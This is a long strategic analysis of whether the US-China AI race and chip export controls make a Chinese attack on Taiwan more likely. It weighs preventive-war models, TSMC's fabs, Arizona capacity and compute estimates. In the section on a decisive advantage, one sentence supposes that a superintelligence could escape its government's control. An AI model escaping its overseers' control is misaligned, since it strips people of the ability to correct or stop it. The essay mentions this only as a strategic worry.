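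Fearon stresses how much work it takes to turn a good idea into a working weapon. An AI system might design an excellent drone swarm, but someone still has to build the factories, work out thousands of production details and train units to use the drones. People in different parts of an organization also have conflicting goals and withhold information, and a better model doesn't fix that. Fearon therefore thinks AI's largest military effect may come from making one country's defense industry far more efficient than any other's, which would depend on government and industry as much as on the AI itself. China has an enormous manufacturing base, so it could make up for somewhat worse models by putting them to use faster.

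AI could help either side in a war over Taiwan. In Fearon's example of a dangerous early lead, better targeting helps China disable American forces at the start of an attack on the island. Chip denial makes that lead less likely. But Fearon guesses that the technology will favor defenders once several countries have it, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. An army invading Taiwan would be exposed all the way across the strait.

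If that guess is right, Chinese leaders might see their chances of a successful landing shrink even if China could buy all the Nvidia processors it wanted, because Taiwanese and American forces would still get better at finding and sinking its ships. Chip denial would then be only part of the reason those chances were shrinking, and ending it would not restore them.

Cyberattacks are harder to judge. If both sides can break into each other's military networks, neither can be sure that its own systems will work in a war, and Fearon thinks this could make both a little more reluctant to start one. If only one side could remove intrusions from its own networks and disable the enemy's communications, it would have a large advantage, at least for a while. Cyber operations may depend heavily on how many AI agents a country can run, so they are one of the likelier ways for a chip shortage to become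 a military weakness.

### The case for a decisive advantage

Some people expect AI to do much more than improve weapons. Delaney describes a decisive strategic advantage as unrivaled dominance, in which the leader is militarily far stronger than its competitors. In the same volume as Fearon, Karl Mueller of RAND lists what enthusiasts think AGI could provide: attacks that no other state can resist, defenses that stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating an enemy's politics.

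The usual explanation of how a country could gain such an advantage is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems at an increasing pace. In Delaney's account, a small lead could grow quickly once one country had automated AI research, and that country could then interfere with its rivals' AI programs while it built up its industry and armed forces. Its systems would have to become much better than its rivals' and stay that way long enough for the country to build something with them, so reaching a milestone a week early would not be enough.

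Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think governments would fear this prospect enough to sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Chinese leaders could also fear an American superintelligence that escaped American control, since it might be as dangerous to them as one that obeyed Washington.

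### The case against

Fearon's main objection is that China has nuclear weapons. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so even a richer or better-armed enemy can't safely conquer it. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear arsenal makes an invasion far too dangerous. AI would change this only if it enabled a strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, or a nearly perfect defense against them.

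Fearon doubts that AI could do either. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at the same time, and its thousands of parts would have to work together without a full-scale rehearsal. The other side could also respond by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, adding decoys, moving missile submarines into inland lakes or hiding weapons near their targets. Some of these responses would be dangerous, but they would be much cheaper than a war over Taiwan.

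Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger is not improbable just because it is hard to imagine. They compare speculation about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives Chinese planners little to act on, because someone who thinks superintelligence could do anything has no particular reason to believe that taking Taiwan would stop it.

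Nuclear weapons also protect China's survival better than they protect its chance of taking Taiwan. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons and could benefit from American AI without anyone threatening Beijing. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. How much each side cares about the outcome then matters at least as much as its conventional strength. If Chinese leaders care more about Taiwan than American leaders do, they would keep some bargaining power even with much worse AI. But they would have to risk nuclear war to use it, and might reasonably prefer to act while they could still win a conventional war.

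Even a large lead might not last. Delaney points out that China could follow closely, perhaps by stealing the files that contain a finished model. An essay published by RAND (2026) compares AI competition to a pentathlon, with separate races that include developing AGI, using AI in the military and adopting it across the economy. A country that loses the race to AGI could pull ahead in another, especially if accidents and misuse offset much of the winner's gains. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the contest is winner-takes-all. Many of the dangers they describe would remain after a country had learned to control its AGI, so being first would not let it safely use the technology however it wanted.

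The United States seems unlikely to gain an AI lead large enough to dictate terms to a nuclear-armed China unless an intelligence explosion goes very far. A lead that makes a landing on Taiwan harder for five or ten years is much more plausible. That smaller lead could still give Beijing a reason to hurry, but Beijing would have far less to lose by waiting than if its survival were at stake.

### When a rival would attack to stop AGI

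Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND have studied when a country would use force over AGI. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sets out: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. A simple formula can combine them. A government would attack if

e × s × h × L > W

Here s is the chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage, h is the chance that it then uses it to do harm, and L is the resulting loss. The variable e is the share of this danger that an attack would remove, and W is the loss from the attack itself.

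**The expected shift in power (s and L).** In Burdette and Demelash's analysis, the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect whoever is first to stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind has time to catch up. China's seven-month lag in models makes a lasting loss look less likely, but its chip shortage makes one look more likely.

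**How well an attack would work (e).** In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of targets in the other's AI industry without nuclear weapons. Taiwan's fabs are easier to reach, but destroying them would leave the chips already in American data centers running.

**What an attacker would lose (W).** Cyberattacks and sabotage take few resources and are hard to trace, so a government might try them even with little chance of success. Mueller thinks large attacks would be much easier to deter, because the attacker could expect heavy retaliation. A war over Taiwan would be one of these large attacks.

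**How inevitable conflict seems (h).** Leaders have less to lose by fighting now if they think the rival will attack or bully them once it is stronger. Delaney argues that Beijing would not trust Washington to respect its sovereignty, since the United States has sometimes sought to overthrow governments it saw as hostile. But Delaney adds that using a decisive advantage could still harm the United States, particularly if a few Chinese nuclear weapons survived.

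Suppose that Chinese leaders put s at 0.5, h at 0.8 and L at 100, and think a war would remove half of the danger. The left side is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 20, so they don't attack if they expect to lose 40 by fighting. If they became certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it for harm, the left side would rise to 50 and they would attack. But if they thought a war would remove only 30 percent of the danger, the same certainty would raise the left side only to 30, and they would not attack.

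This calculation leaves out the value of Taiwan itself. If Chinese leaders put the harm of a war at 40, valued their chance of winning the island at 25, and weighted their fear of American AI at 20, neither motive alone would justify a war, but together, at 45, they would. So fear of AI could lead them to attack even though it was a weak motive on its own.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios in which such pressures could lead to war. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a preventive war is more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks, which can include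 strikes short of war.

As the trailing country, China would be the one fighting to prevent a monopoly, so this finding implies that it is the less likely attacker. One plausible reason is that China would have to start a dangerous war over a technology that did not exist yet, while a country that already had AGI would know what it stood to lose. The leader also has options short of war, including chip denial. But the study is about attacks meant to affect who has AGI, so it is much less relevant to a government that wants Taiwan regardless of AGI and worries that AI will soon put the island out of reach.

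Delaney puts the chance of sabotage much higher. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, and a 60 percent chance that it would then take hostile action that delayed American AI by at least six months. Together these imply a 42 percent chance of such a delay. But hostile action here includes everything from cyberattacks on data centers to nuclear strikes, and Delaney thinks the more extreme actions are much less likely. Delaney doesn't list an attack on Taiwan among the options. Even a China badly frightened by American AI would have easier and more direct ways to slow it down than attacking Taiwan.

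Rendall and colleagues also doubt that either country would start a war to stop the other's AI, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and they find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They see more danger if one side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They treat Taiwan mostly as an aggravating factor, because an AI race would add to existing tensions and make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war.

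### What China's leaders seem to believe

All the numbers in the formula are guesses about the future, and Chinese leaders will act on their own guesses, right or wrong. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how soon it arrives. AI is also harder to measure than ships or missiles, so two governments can look at the same models and reach very different conclusions about who is ahead.

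The public evidence suggests that China's top leaders see AI as very important but do not expect one country to win everything by reaching superintelligence first. The "AI Plus" plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025 mainly aims to get AI into ordinary use, and it targets 70 percent adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were racing the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. Beijing's reluctance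 to import the H200 chip is also consistent with this interpretation.

None of this shows what Xi says in private. China could hide a large effort, and a government that was behind would have good reason to sound relaxed. Beijing may also be calm, Mueller suggests, because it is content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then to copy their work and put it to better use. In that case a preventive attack could backfire, because it would damage the research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI.

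These beliefs could change quickly. Delaney expects China's awareness to grow as AI becomes more capable, and argues that an intelligence explosion lasting months or years would give Beijing time to notice and respond. A much faster one might surprise Beijing, while a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive lead. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might feel as desperate as Japan's did in 1941 if they saw themselves decisively losing the AI race.

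American officials and companies can influence what Beijing believes. President Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and AI companies attract investment by promising that their technology will change everything. Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to oversell AGI's military potential when its rival feels insecure, but concedes that the government has much less influence here than the industry. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the belief that the first country to develop AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage encourages an all-out race, which itself endangers the United States.

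Chip denial may also affect these beliefs. Washington's efforts to keep AI chips out of China show how much it thinks they matter, which could lead Chinese officials who doubted that AI would be decisive to reconsider. The controls could make Beijing more afraid of falling behind even if they did little to slow its AI development.

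## What an attack would do to each side's supply of chips

Fear of American AI would give Beijing a reason to attack Taiwan only if an attack would reduce the danger. An attack might do that if China captured TSMC's fabs and ran them, or stopped them from supplying the United States. Another argument is that chip denial has removed a restraint on Beijing, even if a war would not help China in AI, because a country that has already lost access to Taiwan's best chips no longer has to worry about losing them in a war.

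China could capture working fabs only by invading Taiwan and winning without wrecking them, but it could stop their exports with just a blockade or some missiles.

### Capturing TSMC's fabs

The economist Copeland cited on seizing Taiwan's chip plants was Chen Wenling, chief economist of a research center overseen by China's main economic planning agency. According to the translation in *Deterrence Gap*, a study for the US Army War College (McKinney and Harris, 2024), Chen said that if the West imposed destructive sanctions on China like those on Russia, China would have to recover Taiwan and bring TSMC "back into China's hands". Chen added that TSMC was planning six factories in the United States and that China must not let it complete the move.

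The remark is weak evidence that Beijing would go to war for chips, because Chen Wenling was describing a response to sanctions and the government censored what she said. But it does show that at least one well-placed economist thought China would gain less from seizing TSMC as the company moved its factories abroad.

Some Americans have feared the same thing. In 2021 Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States was 110 miles away from going from two generations ahead in chips to perhaps two generations behind. McKinney and Harris explain that denying China chips might make capture more tempting. If China can't buy the best chips and lacks the machines to make them, it can get them only by taking them.

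The usual objection is that captured fabs would not run. McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, published by Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a more restrained American foreign policy, gives several reasons:

- **Damage.** Fighting could destroy the fabs, and even an uncontrolled shutdown damages their equipment. A commission that advises the US Congress on China concluded in 2021 that repairs would take months or years.
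- **Tools and parts.** ASML and three American companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) supply essential equipment, and all of them could stop deliveries.
- **Materials.** An industry study counted at least 50 points in the chip supply chain where production is concentrated in one region, and the vast majority are in the United States or allied countries. Japan, for example, supplies specialty chemicals for printing the patterns.
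- **Staff.** Chipmakers were already short of skilled workers, and an occupying army would have trouble keeping TSMC's engineers.

Pham and Scholten (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Chain of Peace* by considering the opposite case. They argue that if TSMC could make its best chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have a strong incentive to invade, because it could take over the fabs and reach the frontier of chipmaking in one step.

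McKinney and Harris think this objection is naive. They note that about 10 percent of Taiwan's chip experts had already moved to China, and they expect that bribery and coercion would win over many others. They also doubt that the outside world would keep up an embargo after losing its main source of advanced chips. McKinney (2024) adds in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* that Chinese engineers have got more out of older lithography machines than many people expected, and that with time they would probably get captured fabs working well enough.

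McKinney's point about time is the strongest of these replies, but it also limits the argument. SMIC learned to make 7-nanometer chips on machines that ASML had sold it, with foreign parts and servicing. Running EUV machines without the manufacturer's help would be much harder. Even if Chinese engineers never restarted TSMC's production lines, they could take the machines apart and learn from them, which might speed up China's own EUV program. But these benefits would mostly arrive in the 2030s, too late for a government that feared losing the AI race within a few years. The fabs are more plausible as a bonus for a government that invades for other reasons than as a reason to invade.

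### Cutting off the American supply

China would not need to run the fabs if its aim was to keep their chips from the Americans. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, set out this argument in detail:

1. American AI companies lead Chinese ones by only a few months, largely because they have better access to advanced chips.
2. Taiwan makes nearly all of those chips, and export controls keep them from China. The American advantage therefore depends on an island that China might be able to cut off.
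3. Chinese leaders may not expect AGI soon. But rapid American progress, continued export controls and talk in Washington of winning the race could change their minds.
4. If they decided that China was not catching up fast enough, they might try to slow the Americans down, much as Washington has tried to slow China. Beijing has already restricted exports of rare earth metals and magnets, but that leverage may weaken over time.
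5. An attack on Taiwan could then serve two purposes at once, by achieving unification and by reducing the American lead in AI.

Besides the familiar window for Beijing to act before American AI improves further, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also describe one that closes as TSMC builds fabs in Arizona. Cutting off Taiwan's chips would do less harm to the United States once more of its supply comes from elsewhere, so a Chinese government that wanted to inflict that harm would have to act before the American plants were ready. In August 2025, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

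They expect politics to remain the main influence on China's Taiwan policy, and they do not predict a war. They list reasons for Xi to hold back, including a fragile economy and doubts about the army. Beijing may also be betting that the excitement about AGI is overblown. But they worry about the timing, because the army's 2027 deadline falls in the same year as a Communist Party congress, and both Taiwan and the United States elect presidents in 2028.

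The argument is stronger than the one about capture because it does not require China to have intact fabs, willing engineers or foreign parts. Its weakest step is the third, since there is little public sign that China's leaders expect one country to win everything through AGI.

A cutoff would also have to last. Fabs could resume exports soon after a short blockade ended, so China would have to keep the island closed for years, conquer it or destroy the fabs. Chips are small and valuable enough to leave by air, so a quarantine that covered only ships would not stop them directly, but it could slow production by holding up the fuel Taiwan imports to generate electricity.

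### How much Arizona could replace

In July 2026, TSMC added $100 billion to the $165 billion it had already committed to its American plans, to pay for at least four more fabs and packaging plants, according to James (2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*).

Most of this capacity does not exist yet. The first fab makes 4-nanometer chips, the generation used for Nvidia's Blackwell. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that TSMC would start moving equipment into the second fab in late 2026 and into the third in September 2027. The company broke ground on a fifth on December 4, 2026, but has given no date for production there. The second fab will make 3-nanometer chips, and GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) says volume production will start there in the second half of 2027. Nvidia's Rubin chips are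 from that generation, so Arizona should then be able to make chips close to Nvidia's best.

Handel Jones, head of the research firm International Business Strategies, estimates that TSMC's Arizona site produces about 30,000 wafers a month. Taiwan produces 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month. Jones puts Arizona's share of TSMC's global supply at 10 to 12 percent on this basis, and says the site helps but doesn't change the situation much. These figures come from 三立新聞網's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a New York Times report. It adds that Taiwanese rules require TSMC's overseas fabs to stay at least one generation behind those in Taiwan. The actual gap is about two generations, and it will probably still be two when the second Arizona fab opens, because Taiwan should be making 1.6-nanometer chips by then.

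TSMC also plans a packaging plant in Arizona and is working with outside companies in the meantime. Until the plant or those companies can package AI chips in large numbers, chips made in Arizona will still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, and a blockade would hold them up too.

### What each side would have left

Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 are 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia and 880,000 for Huawei. A rough calculation of a cutoff's effect starts from these figures and assumes that all production and packaging in Taiwan stops for a year. It also assumes that Huawei loses its foreign memory and is left with the chips that use Chinese memory, worth about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

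If nobody outside Taiwan can package Nvidia's chips, its new supply falls to almost nothing. If other companies can package them and Arizona makes 11 percent of Nvidia's chips, matching its share of TSMC's wafers, Nvidia still gets

0.11 × 23 million ≈ 2.5 million H100-equivalents

or five times Huawei's output.

But Arizona's wafer output is a poor guide to how many AI chips it could make in an emergency, because much of its capacity now goes to other products. TSMC's Arizona fab supplies Apple with 100 million chips a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). If each chip measures about a square centimeter, a wafer yields roughly 600, and Apple's order uses nearly half of the fab's 360,000 wafers a year.

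Washington could order the plant to make AI chips instead. Nvidia's B300 joins two dies of about 800 square millimeters each. Around 60 of these fit on a wafer, and if two thirds of them work, each wafer yields 40. Arizona could then produce

360,000 × 40 ÷ 2 = 7.2 million chips

a year. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, that is 18 million, or nearly four fifths of what Nvidia makes in 2026.

| Situation | Nvidia's new supply (H100-equivalents a year) | Huawei's new supply | Nvidia's lead |
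|---|---|---|---|
| No war | 23 million | 880,000 | 26 times |
| Cutoff, with no packaging outside Taiwan | Close to 0 | 500,000 | None |
| Cutoff, with packaging elsewhere and 11 percent of Nvidia's chips from Arizona | 2.5 million | 500,000 | 5 times |
| Cutoff, with packaging elsewhere and only AI chips from Arizona | Up to 18 million | 500,000 | Up to 36 times |

The last row is an upper limit that the United States could not reach quickly. A fab needs months to switch products, and millions of chips would need packaging capacity that does not yet exist outside Taiwan, as well as HBM, most of which comes from South Korea, close to the fighting. But the calculation suggests that packaging may limit the United States more than wafers do. If so, the second window could close well before Arizona makes most of America's advanced chips.

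The best time to attack also depends on how one measures the damage. In 2026 the United States would lose about 20 million H100-equivalents a year if a cutoff left it only Arizona's 11 percent. By 2028 Nvidia may be making nearly 100 million a year. If Arizona made and packaged a quarter of them, the United States would lose 75 million, almost four times as many. By this measure, Beijing could do more harm by waiting. But the United States would still get 25 million a year, while Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about one million from Chinese HBM. A government that wanted to overtake the United States would care more about how many chips each side had after a cutoff, and that comparison favors acting early.

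### Chips that are already installed

An attack that cut off the chip supply would, like chip denial, stop only new chips. Suppose, using invented stocks, that the United States has 40 million H100-equivalents installed and China has 4 million, and that each loses 10 percent of its chips a year to breakdowns. Suppose also that the United States gets no new chips after the attack, while China adds 0.5 million in the first year and doubles its production every year, which is a generous assumption for China in wartime.

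Three years after an attack, the United States would have about 29 million chips and China about 6 million, a lead of less than five times. Without a war, if the United States added 23 million a year, it would have about 91 million after three years, or 15 times as many as China. After an attack, China would not overtake the United States until the sixth year.

The length of the outage therefore matters a great deal. McCallion cites a 2021 industry estimate that the rest of the world would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace Taiwan's foundries if they were lost for good. The new plants in Arizona should shorten that time, at least for AI chips.

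In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would hurt Western AI far more than Chinese AI, because China has invested heavily in its own chip production. They think an invasion could reverse the West's advantage in chips and even give China a decisive advantage in AI. They conclude that the United States and other countries should build chip factories at home.

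If China attacked Taiwan, the United States would certainly lose more new chips than China would, because it gets far more of them now. A decisive Chinese advantage is much less likely. It would require China to keep expanding its chip production during a war in which the Dutch, Japanese and Americans would probably stop supplying parts and servicing machines, and in which Chinese fabs might be attacked. It would also require the United States to fail to rebuild its chip supply for years.

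A cutoff could do more harm if AI progress were very fast, because the contest might be decided during three years without new chips. But the chips already installed would then matter more too, and the United States would start with most of them. An attack meant to stop an American intelligence explosion might come too late if the data centers needed for it already had their chips.

### What China would still lose

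Chip denial could also make war more likely even if China would gain nothing from attacking the fabs. The silicon shield idea has two versions. In one, China holds back because it would lose Taiwanese chips that its economy needs. In the other, China holds back because it expects the United States to defend Taiwan to protect its own supply of chips. McKinney traces the idea to the second version, which compared Taiwan's chips to Kuwait's oil.

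McKinney and Harris argue that export controls have weakened one deterrent to a Chinese attack, the fear of losing Taiwan's chips. If a war destroyed TSMC, China's own fabs could replace most of the simpler chips, and a larger share each year. China was already losing access to the advanced ones, and they write that "Soon, nothing will be left to take away." They would have preferred Washington to let China stay dependent on Taiwan's chips and make sure it feared losing them. McKinney later argued more generally that the more chips Washington withholds in peacetime, the less of a shock China suffers when a war cuts off the rest.

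They treat this as one of four changes that make an invasion more likely. The others are the breakdown of the "one China" formulas that let all sides avoid the question of Taiwan's status, slower Chinese growth, and a military advantage that Beijing may soon lose. Because of these four changes, they put the chance of an invasion within ten years near the top of a 51 to 80 percent range. That is a minority view, since only 10 percent of specialists in a survey they cite thought an invasion in that period was likely. They don't say how much of their estimate is due to chips, so it can't be used to measure the effect of chip denial.

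China still has substantial chip imports to lose, so the claim that it has almost nothing left to lose was too strong, even for chips. The controls cover advanced AI chips and certain Chinese buyers, but China can still import most of the chips that go into phones, cars and household appliances. CFR's *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, published about a year after the first controls, says China was still importing more than $400 billion worth of chips a year. That figure covers imports from every country, but a war over Taiwan could disrupt many of them through fighting or sanctions. China's growing output of simple chips would replace some of the lost imports, but fewer of the advanced processors used in phones and laptops.

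McCallion doubts that the risk of losing chips ever restrained Beijing much. If the economic damage from losing them can deter Beijing, then Beijing has a reason to wait until it no longer needs them. If Beijing is willing to fight the United States for Taiwan, losing some chips is unlikely to stop it. A RAND study that McCallion cites estimated that a year of severe war with the United States would reduce China's GDP by 25 to 35 percent.

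McKinney and Harris cite a forecast that the 2022 controls would take at least 0.6 percentage points off China's yearly growth. Suppose the denied chips are worth 0.6 percent of GDP a year to China, and a war would cost it 30 percent of GDP from other losses. If China still had access to those chips, a war would cut it off from them too, raising the total cost to 30.6 percent. Chip denial has then removed about one fiftieth of the cost of war. This could matter to a government that was already almost willing to attack, but hardly to one that was far from it.

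The calculation would be wrong if AI became much more important to the economy or the army than it was in 2022. Losing access to the best chips in a war would then do serious harm, and a China that could still buy them would have more to lose by attacking. McKinney's reply to the critics is also reasonable, though limited. China wanted Taiwan long before anyone made chips there, but that doesn't show that the losses it would suffer are irrelevant to when Beijing acts.

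### Whether chokepoints deter war

Pham and Scholten agree with McKinney and Harris that export controls weaken a restraint, but they think it comes from outside Taiwan. Russia sold large amounts of energy to Europe and still invaded Ukraine, then found other buyers fairly easily. They conclude from this case and their own research on trade and conflict that total trade matters less than whether a country depends on goods it cannot replace.

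China depends on Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and American design software, and taking Taiwan would not give it control of any of them. But every restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to find a substitute, and once they have one, the threat of a cutoff no longer works.

A threat to withhold something works only while China is still receiving it. ASML doesn't sell EUV machines to China, so the Dutch government can't threaten to cut them off. But Chinese fabs still rely on foreign companies to service their older lithography machines and to supply many parts and materials. Washington also lifted its restrictions on chip design software in July 2025, so it could threaten to reimpose them. China therefore still has a good deal to lose, although less than before 2022.

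TSMC's dependence on foreign suppliers does more to deter China from seizing the fabs than from cutting off the supply of chips. China would need those suppliers to run the fabs, but not to keep chips from the Americans. The same suppliers could also stop helping China's own chip industry, which China would need in order to catch up during a cutoff. The threat of losing their help therefore offers some deterrence against a cutoff too.

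Pham and Scholten admit that their advice depends on when war is likely. If the risk is spread over decades, it makes sense to preserve China's dependence. Someone who thinks the danger is mostly in the next few years might reasonably prefer to keep China's chips and weapons worse now, even if that leaves China less restrained later.

### The threat to destroy the fabs

In their 2021 article "Broken Nest", McKinney and Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its chipmaking machinery if China invaded. Beijing could then expect no windfall from conquest, and China would also lose the chips it gets from Taiwan. McKinney thinks the threatened loss has to be permanent, because an invader who expects to get the fabs working eventually still has something to gain.

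China's Taiwan Affairs Office published a full-page rebuttal of the proposal. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, said that destroying TSMC would do $2 trillion of damage to the world economy in the first year. Taiwan's intelligence chief said there was no need for such a plan because the fabs would be useless to China anyway. McKinney answers that an invasion would already have wrecked the world economy, and that telling Beijing the fabs will be left standing almost invites it to invade.

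The harder problem is making a threat to destroy Taiwan's chip industry credible. Once Taiwan had lost a war, its people would gain nothing by destroying their largest industry, and their defense minister has said they would not let the Americans do it. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that the Dutch company ASML could disable its EUV machines in Taiwan remotely. That may offer a more believable threat, because ASML would not be destroying its own country's livelihood. But the signal might not reach the machines, because Taiwan's internet traffic depends on 15 undersea cables, which China could cut before landing troops, and McKinney considers the island's satellite links inadequate.

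In 2021, McKinney and Harris proposed threatening to destroy Taiwan's chipmaking machines if China attacked. The threat makes sense against a government that wants to capture the fabs, but it could backfire against one that wants to cut off the American chip supply, since destroying the machines would do that for Beijing. At the time of the proposal, China could still buy advanced AI chips from Taiwan and would have lost them too. Chip denial has since reduced China's share of the loss. Disabling the machines only after China had captured them would still keep Beijing from using them, but Washington would have to accept the loss of their output.

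### Whether the United States would fight for the fabs

The American form of the silicon shield helps deter an attack only if Beijing believes that Washington would fight for Taiwan's chips. McCallion thinks fighting for them would be a mistake, because a war with China would do far more damage than a chip shortage. China could reach the same conclusion and doubt that Washington would do it. But American leaders could also decide to fight for other reasons, including their credibility with allies, so doubt that they would fight for chips does not make intervention unlikely.

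TSMC's move to Arizona could make the United States either less or more willing to fight for Taiwan. Pham and Scholten warn that if the United States makes enough chips at home, it will be less willing to defend the island. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, fears that the investment will tie Washington more closely to Taiwan and pull it into a war that is not worth fighting. Both could be right at different times. For now, the Arizona plants still depend on packaging, research and engineers in Taiwan, so a larger American operation gives Washington more to protect there. Once the plants can operate without that support, Taiwan's fabs will matter less to the United States.

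New fabs and packaging plants in Arizona reduce what China could gain in AI by attacking Taiwan, which should make an attack less tempting to a government worried about the American lead. But a government that wants the island for its own sake might welcome the plants if it thought they made the United States less likely to fight.

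## The case for waiting until China makes its own chips

Even if attacking Taiwan would help China in AI, Beijing might do better to attack later, or never. The closing-window argument holds only if attacking soon would serve Beijing better than waiting or getting compute in some other way. People who expect Beijing to wait rely on four claims: China's chip supply is growing, its military position near Taiwan may improve, a war would cut off foreign tools that its chip industry still needs, and its leaders could not undo a failed attack.

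### What China gains with time

The claim about supply is the best supported. Huawei's output could be at least 13 times as large in 2030 as in 2026 if Chinese memory makers meet their targets, and the government is helping to create demand. According to Fortune (2026), China is allocating roughly 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) to data centers over five years. If half of that went to chips at Huawei's price of about $40,000 per H100-equivalent, it would buy about 735,000 H100-equivalents a year, which is most of what Huawei makes in 2026.

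But China's chip plans often run late. In 2024 the online magazine Domino Theory described the country as nowhere near its 2025 goal of making 70 percent of the chips it uses. More delays would lengthen the wait, and Beijing might lose patience.

The military claim is much weaker. China has been building warships quickly, and its army could use the time to recover from the recent purges. But Taiwan and the United States can also use those years to prepare. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 4 Taiwan* (2022) suggested that Taiwan's leaders might learn from Ukraine to stockpile critical materials and prepare to fight a larger enemy by unconventional means. If AI also makes ships easier to find and sink, as James Fearon guesses, China's odds could get worse even as its navy grows.

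The chip analyst Hutcheson (2026), in *The Chip Insider*, thinks Xi's order for the army to be ready by 2027 makes a decision urgent by 2027 or 2028 at the latest. The order alone doesn't make it urgent, because an army that is ready in 2027 will still be ready in 2029 unless its enemies improve faster.

War would also hurt the industry that Beijing is waiting for. Chinese fabs still buy most of their tools from foreign companies. American controls already limit this trade, and American Affairs notes that the 2022 rules also restricted what American citizens and companies could do for Chinese chipmakers. But SemiAnalysis found that China still imported billions of dollars' worth of advanced equipment in 2023. A war would probably turn these partial limits into a full embargo. If China's chip output doubled every year in peacetime and stopped growing in wartime, China would have eight times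 as much output in a war that began in 2030 as in one that began in 2027.

### The value of keeping the choice open

A government that waits can still attack later, but it cannot undo a failed attack. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value."

Suppose that war is worth 50 to China's leaders if their army performs as planned and −30 if it does not, that peace is worth 0, and that they think the two outcomes equally likely. Attacking now is worth

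0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 30 = 10

Now suppose that in three years they will know which outcome to expect. They would then attack only in the good case, so waiting is worth

0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 0 = 25

Waiting is better, even though an attack now also looks worthwhile. It would no longer be better if the chance of the good outcome fell below 20 percent in the meantime, or if the leaders valued a gain three years away at less than 40 percent of the same gain today.

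By 2030 Beijing should know much more about whether Chinese memory and lithography machines work, how much AI changes combat, and whether Washington will sell it chips. It will also know who won Taiwan's 2028 election. But it might not learn how well its army would perform in a major war, which matters most, because the army has not fought one since 1979 and exercises are a limited test. The example therefore overstates the value of waiting, perhaps by a lot.

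Beijing can also pursue Taiwan without a war. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* argues that Xi would rather use a credible threat of force to coerce the island into unification, and considers whether China could gain control of Taiwan's chip industry this way. A failed invasion would ruin that strategy too, because it would make China's threats far less credible.

### Planning an AI industry without Taiwan

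Some of Beijing's choices suggest that it does not expect Taiwan's fabs to solve its chip shortage. Sherry Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, argues in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that the competition has changed the island's importance more for Washington than for Beijing, because China's leaders want the island whatever its economic value.

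Sherry Hsiao's main evidence is a proposal that Chinese regulators were reportedly considering. It would stop Chinese companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made in foreign fabs, including TSMC's. Hsiao reasons that separating China's AI industry from Taiwan's fabs would make little sense if Xi wanted Taiwan mainly for those fabs.

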